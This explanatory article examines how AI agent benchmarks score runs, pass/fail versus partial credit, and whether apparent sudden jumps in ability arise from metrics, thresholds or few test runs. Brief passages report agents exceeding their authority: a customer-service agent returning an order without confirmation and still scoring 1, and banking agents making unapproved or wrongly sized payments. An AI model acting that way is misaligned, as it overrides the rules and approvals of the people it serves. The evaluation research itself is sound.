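# Pass/fail and partial-credit scoring of AI agents, and what each says about sudden jumps in ability

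## How agent tasks are scored, and what counts as a jump

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a shop's order database. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. For each attempt, most benchmarks record only whether the agent completed the whole task. These scores can stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise sharply in the next. People who study AI progress disagree about what such a rise means. The newer model may be able to do something earlier models could not, or the earlier models may have been improving all along in ways the scoring didn't count.

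### One office task and three runs

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software firm, with its own internal websites and with language models in the role of colleagues, and wrote 175 tasks for agents to do there. In one of them the agent manages a sprint, the short fixed period into which software teams divide their work. It has to:

1. move the unfinished items into the next sprint;
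2. message the people responsible for them;
3. download the project's code and run a script that measures how much of it the tests cover;
4. upload a summary report;
5. revise the report after the project manager comments on it.

Each of these is a checkpoint, a verifiable intermediate result that counts as progress through the task. Here a program verifies most of them by inspecting the firm's websites and files, and a language model judges the quality of the report.

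A step is smaller than a checkpoint. At each step the agent reads what its last action produced and picks the next action. Xu and colleagues count every call to the language model as one step, and the best agent they tested averaged about 27 steps per task. A run is an agent's full attempt at one task.

In the run that Xu and colleagues describe, the agent moved the items, sent the messages and downloaded the code, but it failed to run the coverage script and completed nothing after that. The table compares this run (A) with two invented ones.

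| Run | Checkpoints met | Binary score | Share of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fails at the coverage script | 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B: misses only the manager's comments | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C: finishes everything | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1.0 |

Binary scoring gives a run 1 if it meets every success condition of the task and 0 otherwise. A partial-credit score lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the agent meets more of the checkpoints. The last column shows the simplest version. Xu and colleagues instead weight their checkpoints by importance and allow half marks for downloading the code, which gives run A 4 points out of 8. If a developer replaced a model that produces run A with one that produces run B, the score in the last column would double and the binary score would not change. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that most agent evaluations report only the final success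 rate, which hides the differences between models on hard tasks, where nearly every model scores close to zero.

Benchmarks also define completion differently. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. A run scores 1 only if the database ends up identical to the single correct outcome and the agent's replies contain all the information the customer needed. The steps the agent took to get there don't affect the score. *T1-Bench* (2026), by contrast, requires the agent to make every tool call in a reference solution, with the right parameters and matching outputs. *AgencyBench* (2026) grades the finished work from 0 to 10 and passes anything that earns at least 60% of the marks. A 40% pass rate can therefore mean quite different amounts of finished work, depending on the benchmark.

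A score of 1 doesn't always mean the agent did the job properly, either. Yao and colleagues point out that their agent could return a customer's order without asking for confirmation, which breaks the shop's rules, and still score 1.

### Completion rate, pass@k and pass^k

The completion rate is the share of runs that score 1 under binary scoring. In *TheAgentCompany*, the strongest model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks, though several generations of models have come out since. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the same agent can complete a task in one run and fail it in the next. The completion rate doesn't show how much runs vary, so researchers use two further measures for this variation.

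Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Suppose an agent attempts the sprint task ten times and completes it six times, for a completion rate of 0.6. There are 120 ways to pick three of those ten runs. Four of these picks are all failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 116/120, or about 0.97. Twenty are all successes, so the estimate of pass^3 from the same ten runs is 20/120, or about 0.17.

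In general, for n runs of which c succeed, and with C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

A benchmark then averages the result over its tasks. The first formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The paper also explains why one should not simply plug the observed completion rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives a biased estimate. In the example, it would give 0.94 instead of 0.97.

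Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing short programs. It solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@k suits that setting because a programmer with a set of tests can run all hundred programs and keep one that works. Pass@k can also reveal rare successes. On one problem shown in the paper, a single sample had a 0.005 chance of passing the tests, so most single attempts would score zero, but the chance of at least one success in a hundred samples is about 39%.

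Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all k attempts, because a customer whose flight is cancelled by mistake isn't helped by the agent's success in other attempts. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. That is poor, but still well above the 2% or so expected if every task had the same 61% chance of success. The agent must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, or almost always failed them, which a completion rate can't show.

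The gap persists in recent models. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312 on the same 48 tasks. On another group of 18 tasks, both were zero. All of these measures are calculated from binary scores, so when no run succeeds, they can't distinguish an agent that nearly finishes a task from one that makes little progress.

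The formulas hold only if earlier runs leave nothing behind that affects later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains. If the first run at the sprint task moves the unfinished items and nobody resets the website, the second run starts with a fifth of its work done. *AgencyBench* uses "pass@k" differently, to mean passing within k rounds of feedback on the same piece of work rather than succeeding in at least one of k separate runs.

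### Where the question came from

The argument about jumps is older than most agent benchmarks and began with plain language models answering short questions. As developers built models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and used more computation to train them, the models' average error at predicting text fell along a smooth, predictable curve, but scores on particular tasks sometimes did not change smoothly or predictably.

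Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and concluded that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. As model size increases, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold, then rises well above that level. For example, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of small arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached 13 billion parameters.

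Much of the evidence came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that its creators had already proposed indicators for steady improvement ("linearity") and sudden improvement ("breakthroughness"). Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of the tasks by hand, classifying 58 as improving smoothly and 67 as emergent. No model did better than chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fit none of these categories. Wei later included the 67 emergent tasks in a longer list in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) also used BIG-Bench, tracking models' scores over the course of training on 12 tasks that improved gradually and 6 that improved abruptly.

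Tasks with abrupt improvement and tasks with gradual improvement were both common in 2022. The counts are approximate because they depend on what "near random" means, which two of the co-authors decided by discussion. A task's subject matter was also a poor guide to which group it fell into. Arithmetic, the source of some of the earliest examples, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that small improvements that compound can look like emergence when a task takes several steps and only an exactly right final answer earns credit. They thought this explanation was incomplete at best, because they saw the same pattern on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose among given answers.

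### Three things that people call a jump

The word "jump" can suggest a mathematical discontinuity, where a function's value changes at a point without passing through the values in between. No benchmark can show that a model's ability has a discontinuity, because researchers test a finite number of models and a continuous curve can pass through any finite number of points. Wei and colleagues borrow the physics term "phase transition" for their thresholds, which suggests a discontinuity, but their definition does not require one.

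Data can support the weaker claim that scores rise steeply but continuously. Chen and colleagues plotted pass@1 and pass@100 for Codex models of different sizes, and both measures followed a smooth S-shaped curve against the logarithm of the number of parameters. Such a curve may climb quickly in the middle, so someone who saw only the bottom and the top would call the rise sudden, even though models of intermediate size get intermediate scores.

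In other cases, nobody tested models of intermediate size. Berti and colleagues cite as a striking example accuracy on three-digit addition, which was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The last of these models is more than 13 times the size of the second. The gap is wider in DeepMind's Gopher family, where the largest model has 280 billion parameters and the next largest has 7.1 billion. Training the larger one took about 43 times as much computation. Wei and colleagues list truthful question answering, measured by a test called TruthfulQA, as an emergent ability based on this pair. The smaller Gopher models did no better than chance, and the largest did more than 20% better. These results fit a sudden jump somewhere between the two sizes and a gradual improvement equally well.

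The same happens with agents, because a developer may release successive models months apart and outsiders cannot test the versions in between. In everyday use, a jump is a large rise in score between successive models after a period near zero. A discontinuity, a steep slope or missing data could each produce one.

### Why it matters, and the three views

Wei and colleagues warn that risks could emerge in the same way as useful skills, such as inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content. Berti and colleagues give the prediction of harmful capabilities as a main reason for studying emergence. Suppose a laboratory tests four successive models on a dangerous task with many steps, and they complete it 0%, 0%, 0% and then 60% of the time. If the ability really arrived between the last two models, the people responsible for safeguards had at most one release cycle to prepare. If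 the earlier models were getting steadily further through the task, the laboratory would have had earlier warning had it recorded that progress instead of only completions.

There is some evidence that the second situation occurs. Wei and colleagues measured both accuracy and the probability that models gave to the correct answer on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. The probability improved with model size even among small models whose accuracy was still close to random. It would have shown that something was improving, but not the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

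This has led to three views about agents. The first, which extends the argument that Schaeffer and colleagues made about language models, is that pass/fail scoring produces the jump and partial-credit scoring would show steady improvement. The second is that completion is what matters, because a task left four-fifths done is often worth nothing to the person who wanted it, so a sudden rise in completion is a real change however the checkpoint scores changed. The third is that a pass/fail result means little for one task but becomes informative when pooled over many tasks of graded length. The research organisation METR uses this approach in its time horizon, which estimates the length of task an agent can complete half the time.

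## How binary scoring can turn steady improvement into a jump

The view that the scoring produces the jump rests on a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose a task takes n steps and the agent gets each step right with the same probability p, the step success rate. Suppose also that the steps succeed or fail independently and that one wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes the task only if all n steps go right:

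completion rate = p^n

When developers improve p, an agent's chance of getting each step right, binary scoring measures the change in p^n, its chance of getting all n steps right. The table shows p^n for a task of 32 steps, slightly more than the 27 that the best agent in *TheAgentCompany* averaged.

| Step success rate, p | Completion rate, p^32 | Expected share of steps before the first failure |
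|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 72% | 85% |

An agent with p = 0.80 gets four steps out of five right and completes about 0.08% of its runs. Raising p to 0.90 lifts the completion rate to 3%, and raising it to 0.99 lifts the rate to 72%. Someone who tested these three agents might well overlook the first gain and call the second a breakthrough, although p rose by ten percentage points the first time and nine the second.

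The last column gives partial credit for the steps that the agent finishes before its first mistake. The agent earns credit for step k only if steps 1 to k all go right, which has probability p^k. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by n gives

expected share = (p + p² + … + p^n) / n = p(1 − p^n) / ((1 − p)n)

This score rises far less abruptly. Between p = 0.80 and p = 0.99 it grows about sevenfold, while the completion rate grows about 900-fold. A developer who switched to this kind of partial credit would therefore see signs of progress earlier. The score still curves upward, because every term after the first does. It rises 15 points between 0.80 and 0.90 and 58 points between 0.90 and 0.99.

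A score that credits every correct step, including those after a mistake, does rise in a straight line with p, because its expected value is p. Such a score is easy to compute for the digits of a sum. It makes less sense for the sprint task, where an agent that can't run the coverage script has no coverage figures to report, however good it is at writing reports.

### The argument about metrics

The argument goes back to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who made it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* about language models that answer short questions. The steps in their case are tokens, the small chunks of text that a model writes one at a time. They start from the smooth fall in a model's prediction error as its number of parameters, N, grows. For a single token, this error is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token.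 They assume, for illustration, that it equals (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The probability of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about p^L. A footnote concedes that tokens don't really succeed or fail independently, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

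Suppose the correct answer has five digits and p, the chance of getting each digit right, rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95. The chance of a perfect answer rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, while the expected number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, in proportion to 1 − p.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they marked each whole answer right or wrong, the models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly on answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By that measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

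They also generated more test questions. With the larger set, even the smallest models gave exactly right answers more often than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected from p^L. This is arguably stronger evidence than the rescoring, because it reveals the missing progress without changing the pass/fail metric. However, they tested only four models, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the results could miss a sudden change between those two sizes.

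For other families of models, Schaeffer and colleagues had only published results to work with, so they asked which metrics produced the jumps in BIG-Bench. They used an "emergence score", which divides the total rise of a curve by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. A model family that scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gets an emergence score of 4, and one that scores 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.5 gets 50. By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergence. In a list that Wei had annotated by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities:

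- exact string match, which gives 1 if the output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise;
- multiple choice grade, which gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

A share of 92% would mean little if BIG-Bench scored nearly everything by those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores a task by several metrics, and that the jumps did not appear under the others. They also raise the problem of multiple comparisons. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure is about a million), and a few would probably look like jumps by chance.

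### Thresholds

The p^n explanation doesn't apply to multiple choice grade, because a model that picks an option does not have to get a sequence of steps right. The jump can come from a threshold instead. With two options, the grade goes from 0 to 1 when the probability on the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Thresholds could therefore explain the jumps on classification tasks, which had made Wei and colleagues doubt that compounding fully explained sudden jumps.

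Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with LaMDA, a family of Google models. They took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which in the example above moves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size but the benchmark reports only whether it exceeds a fixed value. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score passes that value, even though the score itself keeps rising steadily. Some agent benchmarks use such a cutoff. *AgencyBench* has a pass mark of 60%, so an agent whose work improves from 5.5 to 6.5 out of 10 goes from failing to passing,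 while one that improves from 2 to 5 still fails.

Zhao also describes how an average score can hide progress. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy and half are hard. One model completes 80% of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, for an overall score of 40%. The next completes 60% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, so the overall score stays at 40%. A third completes 60% of both, which raises the overall score to 60%. Judging by the overall score, progress on the hard tasks appears to have begun with the third model, when it began with the second.

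### Making jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues created apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by changing only the metric. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly for some cutoffs. For networks that classify handwritten characters, they gave credit only when the network got every image in a short sequence right, which again turned a smooth curve into an apparent jump. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the effect was especially clear when they plotted only a few model sizes.

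These experiments prove that a metric can be enough to produce a jump, but they can't prove that metrics produced all the jumps others had reported. Schaeffer and colleagues made the claim more strongly in some places than in others. In a caption in the preprint, they wrote that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's chosen metrics". In the published version, they wrote that the choice of metric can explain the observation, and that nothing in the paper should be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was blunter with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, and said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

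The published wording is the one the evidence supports. Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that some reported jumps remain when the metric changes. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, also objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. For exact matches, the formula can predict this, but only if one already knows p and the number of steps.

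### From digits to agents

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) is closer to agent tasks because its questions take several steps of reasoning. Scores for its 19 models stayed close to zero up to about 2 × 10^25 training operations, then surged. The researchers also measured accuracy on each step separately. They fitted a trend to the smaller models, leaving out the five best, and used it to predict the larger models' accuracy. The trend predicted accuracy on every step except the last. In the group of questions called Zodiac, the last step is a simple division, which does not seem like a skill that only large models have. The researchers suggest that errors from the earlier steps had accumulated by then. They did not test this explanation separately, but the pattern is what one would expect if binary scoring of the final answer hid steady progress on the individual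 steps.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to agents. An agent's task requires many steps in sequence, and a single mistake can cause the whole attempt to fail. A slight reduction in the error rate can therefore raise the completion rate dramatically, which an observer may mistake for a new capability. The paper gives this as one reason evaluators find it hard to anticipate what future models will do.

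The formula p^n probably overstates the effect for agents that notice and repair their mistakes. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents passed chains of 20 linked subtasks 74.4% of the time, compared with the 41.4% expected if failures were independent. The formula is still the natural place to start because it is the most favorable case for the argument that binary scoring creates the jump.

### From step success to task length

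One can also fix the completion rate and ask how long a task the agent can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, do this under the same assumptions, a constant and independent p and no recovery from errors. Let H be the number of steps at which the completion rate has fallen to s. Then p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H ln p = ln s, and so

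H = ln s / ln p

with the result rounded up to a whole number of steps. For s = 0.5, an agent with p = 0.90 manages about 7 steps. With p = 0.99 it manages 69, the figure that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also gives, and with p = 0.999 it manages 693.

When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so the length completed half the time is approximately

H ≈ ln 2 / (1 − p)

An agent that makes half as many errors can therefore complete tasks about twice as long. Sinha and colleagues also differentiate H and find that it increases by about ln 2 / (1 − p)² per unit of p. Raising p by a tenth of a percentage point adds about 0.07 of a step at p = 0.90, but about 7 steps at p = 0.99.

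They then work backwards from a length that doubles at regular intervals. If H = 2^t after t intervals, p must satisfy p^(2^t) = 1/2, which gives

p = 2^(−1/2^t)

| Length completed half the time (steps) | p required | Gain in p over the previous row (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | |
| 2 | 0.707 | 20.7 |
| 4 | 0.841 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 0.917 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 0.958 | 4.1 |
| 32 | 0.979 | 2.1 |
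| 64 | 0.989 | 1.1 |

Each doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in single-step accuracy than the one before. After a while, progress on a benchmark of single steps would almost stop, while the length of task that the agent can complete kept growing exponentially. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can give a false impression of diminishing returns. They offer this to reconcile slowing scores on such tests with METR's time horizon, which had been doubling about every seven months by METR's estimate when they wrote.

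The paper's derivation shows that shrinking gains in p *can* sustain exponential growth in H. It assumes the exponential growth and finds the p that would produce it, so it is not evidence that p follows this path in practice. The paper's H also counts steps, whereas METR measures tasks by the time a skilled human needs, and the two grow together only if longer tasks have proportionally more steps. Finally, p is not constant in the paper's experiments, because accuracy per step falls as the task goes on.

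### How fast completion rises in time

The curve of p^n against p gets steeper near p = 1 as n grows. But people watching AI progress see completion rates over time, and the shape of that curve also depends on how p changes over time. Longer tasks therefore don't necessarily show more sudden jumps from one year to the next.

The following calculation is not from the papers above, but it uses only the formula p^n. Suppose the error per step halves every T months. To simplify the algebra, we measure the error as e = −ln p, which is almost the same as 1 − p when errors are rare. The completion rate is then exp(−ne).

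1. The completion rate reaches 10% when ne = ln 10, or about 2.303.
2. It reaches 90% when ne = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.
3. Between these two points, e has to fall by a factor of 2.303 / 0.105, or about 21.9.
4. Since 2^4.45 is about 21.9, this takes about 4.45 halvings, or 4.45 T months.

The number of steps cancels out in the third line. A task twice as long needs half the error rate for any given completion rate, so the agent reaches that rate T months later, but the rise in completion rate takes the same amount of time.

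If p instead rises by a fixed amount each month, the completion rate on a long task goes from 10% to 90% about four times as fast when the task is four times as long. This is because p has to rise by only about 2.2/n to produce that change.

The next table compares the two cases, both starting at p = 0.75. In one, the error rate 1 − p halves every six months, and in the other, p rises by one percentage point a month.

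| Steps in the task | Errors halving: month when completion reaches 10% | Errors halving: months from 10% to 90% | Linear p: month when completion reaches 10% | Linear p: months from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 25.5 | 0 | 23.7 |
| 32 | 11.1 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| 128 | 22.9 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 1.7 |

(The times under halving differ slightly because the table uses 1 − p rather than −ln p. They approach 4.45 × 6 = 26.7 months as tasks get longer.)

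If p grows linearly, the 128-step task goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding in under two months, which most people would call a jump. But the linear growth has to end soon after that, because p would reach 1 in month 25. It would also require that cutting the error rate from 1% to zero take no longer than cutting it from 25% to 24%, which seems unlikely for most kinds of engineering.

In their illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that −ln p falls by the same fraction every time the number of parameters grows by a given factor. On their plot of accuracy against the logarithm of model size, a longer answer therefore shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. Their model explains why longer answers require larger models, but not why the ability should appear more suddenly. The suddenness has to be explained by the gaps between model sizes, such as the 26-fold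 gap at the top of the GPT-3 family.

Halving the error e can raise the completion rate by at most 25 percentage points, from 25% to 50%, so a larger rise between two successive models means that the error fell by more than half. The limit exists because halving e turns a completion rate c into its square root, since exp(−ne/2) is the square root of exp(−ne). If a developer released a new model each time the error halved, the completion rates might be 1%, 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%.

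This changes how one should read the three models at the start, with completion rates of roughly 0%, 3% and 72%. The two gains in p were similar, at ten and nine percentage points, but the first cut the error rate by half, from 20% to 10%, and the second cut it to a tenth, from 10% to 1%. If one measures progress by the proportion of errors removed, the last model was a much bigger advance, and the difference is not just a product of binary scoring. Whether this measure is better than the gain in p depends on how hard it is to remove errors when few remain, which can't be determined from the formula.

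The case against binary scoring is stronger for the period before the rise. In the 128-step task, an agent that improves from p = 0.75 to p = 0.90 cuts its errors by more than half. Its completion rate rises from about 1 in 10^16 to about 1 in 700,000, but no evaluator could detect the difference by counting completions, however p changes over time.

### What a handful of runs can hide

Evaluators estimate completion rates from a limited number of runs, and long agent tasks are expensive to repeat. Suppose an agent fails all ten of its attempts at a task. If its true completion rate is q, the chance of ten failures is (1 − q)^10. This falls to 5% at q = 0.26, so ten failures are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, by the usual one-sided 95% bound. In general, the bound after k failures in k runs is

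1 − 0.05^(1/k)

which gives about 9.5% for 30 runs and 3% for 100.

On the 32-step task, a completion rate of 26% corresponds to a step success rate of about 96%. Ten straight failures are therefore weak evidence of how well the agent performs individual steps. An agent with a 95% step success rate would fail all ten attempts about 12% of the time, and one with a 90% rate would do so about 71% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues include this limited resolution among the causes of apparent emergence, since a test with too few questions can make a weak ability look absent.

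First successes are also hard to interpret when each task is run only a few times. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), which tests agents on command-line tasks with eight attempts each, treats differences of one or two successes as within sampling noise. In one training setting, the agent solved 24 tasks at least once, but it solved 15 of them in only one or two of the eight attempts. If the same agent were tested again, some of those 15 would probably drop to zero successes, and other tasks would seem to become solvable for the first time.

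Steady improvement measured over few runs can produce the pattern in the earlier example of a dangerous task, where four successive models scored 0%, 0%, 0% and 60%. Suppose the first three models had true completion rates of 0.01%, 1% and 10%, each with half the per-step error of its predecessor. If the laboratory gave each model ten runs, there would be about a 31% chance that all three scored zero. The fourth model would need a larger advance, a little over two halvings of the error, to reach 60%. The ability would then seem to appear suddenly, although the third model already had a one-in-ten chance of completing the task on each run.

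With a hundred runs per model, the laboratory would almost certainly have seen the third model succeed. More runs help less when the completion rate is even lower. Højmark and colleagues note that an agent with completion rate q needs 1/q runs on average to get its first success. An agent with p = 0.80 on the 32-step task would need about 1,260. The same agent completes an average of four steps before its first mistake, and a few dozen runs would be enough to estimate that average fairly well.

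## How partial credit is scored, and what it shows

To give partial credit, an evaluator has to decide what counts as progress and how to add it up. Benchmarks do this in different ways, and a jump in scores that remains under some of their rules disappears under others.

### Rules for adding up progress

In *AgentBoard*, Ma and colleagues compare the state of the environment with the goal after every action and keep the best match so far. They call this the progress rate. At step t it is

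r_t = max f(s_i, g), taken over all steps i up to t

where s_i is the state after step i, g is the goal, and f measures their similarity from 0 to 1. In a spreadsheet task, f can compare the agent's table directly with the finished one, and in one example a single update to the table raises the rate from 0.47 to 0.49. Where intermediate states are harder to compare, Ma and colleagues split the goal into subgoals and let f be the share that the agent has met. To put a clean egg in the microwave, the agent must open the fridge, take the egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the rate from 0 to 0.25.

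The rate is a maximum, so it never falls: an agent that takes the egg and then puts it back keeps its 0.5. This makes sense for measuring how far an agent can get, but the rate doesn't reflect any damage the agent does afterwards.

Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, apply the same idea to conversations between an agent and a simulated user, and ask whether early progress should earn more. If p(t) is the share of subgoals met by turn t of a conversation with T turns, they offer two scores:

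area under the curve = ∫ p(t) dt, from 0 to T

progress per turn = p(T) / T

Suppose two agents both finish a task in four turns. Starting from zero, the first agent's progress goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and the second agent's goes 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 1. The areas under their progress curves are 2.5 and 1.5, but both agents average 0.25 progress per turn. Chong and colleagues suggest using the area for tasks such as navigation, where finding the right room early makes the rest easier. Progress per turn suits a task like booking a trip, where it doesn't matter whether the flight or the hotel is booked first.

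*TheAgentCompany*, the simulated software firm, adds a bonus for finishing:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

An agent with 4 points out of 5 scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and one with all 5 scores 1.0. Each of the first four points adds 0.1 and the last adds 0.6. Xu and colleagues chose this formula to reward full completion strongly. As a result, a model that improved steadily from 0 points to 5 would still seem to jump at the last checkpoint, even with partial credit.

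*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 web applications, such as a file store, an email client and a flight search. Each task has a short list of checkpoints, and the partial score is the share of checkpoints that pass. Some checkpoints are prerequisites for others. If a prerequisite fails, every checkpoint that depends on it also counts as failed.

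In one task, the agent reads a chat history and creates a file about a client meeting. It is scored on whether it viewed the chat, typed the right name for a new file, wrote that the meeting had moved to next Thursday, and left a file with that name in the directory. If credit for the meeting date depends on having viewed the chat, an agent that guesses Thursday without opening the chat gets credit for neither.

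The two kinds of partial credit from the arithmetic of p^n are the extreme cases of this rule. If no item depends on another, every correct item counts, and if each item depends on the one before, only those before the first mistake count. Most real tasks fall between these two cases.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) scores partial credit much more strictly. It has 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Half are single assignments, and in the other half a simulated manager supplies information, approves payments and changes his instructions. An agent earns weighted credit for the criteria it meets, but scores zero if it fails any mandatory requirement. In 41 attempts, agents made a payment without approval or for a different amount from the one approved, and all 41 attempts scored zero regardless of the quality of the other work.

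The table applies four of these rules to the sprint task, with its five checkpoints weighted equally. Run B, as before, misses only the manager's comments at the end. Run D is a new invented run in which the agent does everything except message the people responsible, which is the second checkpoint.

| Rule | Run B | Run D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checkpoints met | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of checkpoints with a completion bonus | 0.4 | 0.4 |
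| Each checkpoint depends on the one before | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The messages are mandatory | 0.8 | 0 |

Some tasks have no natural checkpoints because the result can always be better or worse. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, give an agent four hours to improve the training algorithm in a research repository. They then run the agent's code from scratch and measure the model it produces with an evaluator the agent never sees. They could have recorded only whether the new algorithm beat the original, but they argue that one bit hides the difference between failing narrowly and failing completely. A score of 0 stands for a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 for the algorithm already in the repository and 1.0 for the theoretical optimum. Between these points,

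- below the original algorithm, the score is 0.1 × the share of the way from the uninformative model to the original;
- above it, the score is 0.1 + 0.9 × the share of the remaining distance to the optimum.

One of the ten tasks is to remove weights from a language model while keeping its perplexity low. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and 1 is perfect. The original algorithm gives a perplexity of 53.4. Chi and colleagues measure progress from there in logarithms, because perplexity is the exponential of the prediction error. An agent that reaches 16.2 lowers the error from 3.98 to 2.79, which is 30% of the way to zero, so it scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37. Measured in raw perplexity, the same agent would have covered 71% of the distance to 1 and scored 0.74. Even a continuous score depends on someone's decision about which improvements count as equal.

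### A high partial score with few tasks finished

When evaluators score the same runs with both pass/fail and partial credit, the gap between the scores shows how much partial progress the pass/fail score misses. *WebArena-Pro* has some of the most useful results because it includes recent models. Codex, Claude Code and GenericAgent are harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools.

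| Agent | Completion rate (%) | Partial score (%) | Average credit in failed runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3 | 75.0 | 34 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 30 |
| OpenCode, Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7 | 73.8 | 33 |
| GenericAgent, Gemini 3.1 Pro with audio and video input | 30.3 | 48.5 | 26 |
| GenericAgent, Gemma4 31B | 30.3 | 46.0 | 23 |
| GenericAgent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3 | 35.4 | 14 |
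| GenericAgent, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 23.7 | 35.5 | 15 |
| GenericAgent, Gemma4 26B A4B | 22.3 | 36.6 | 18 |
| GenericAgent, Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.0 | 17.3 | 13 |

The last column is not in the paper but follows from the other two. Completed runs have a partial score of 1, so if c is the completion rate and S the average partial score, the failed runs earned on average

(S − c) / (1 − c)

Most of Codex's 75% partial score comes from tasks it completed. In the failed runs it met about a third of the items, so the score does not mean that the typical unfinished task was three-quarters done. The partial score for failed runs is worth calculating for any benchmark that reports both pass/fail and partial-credit scores.

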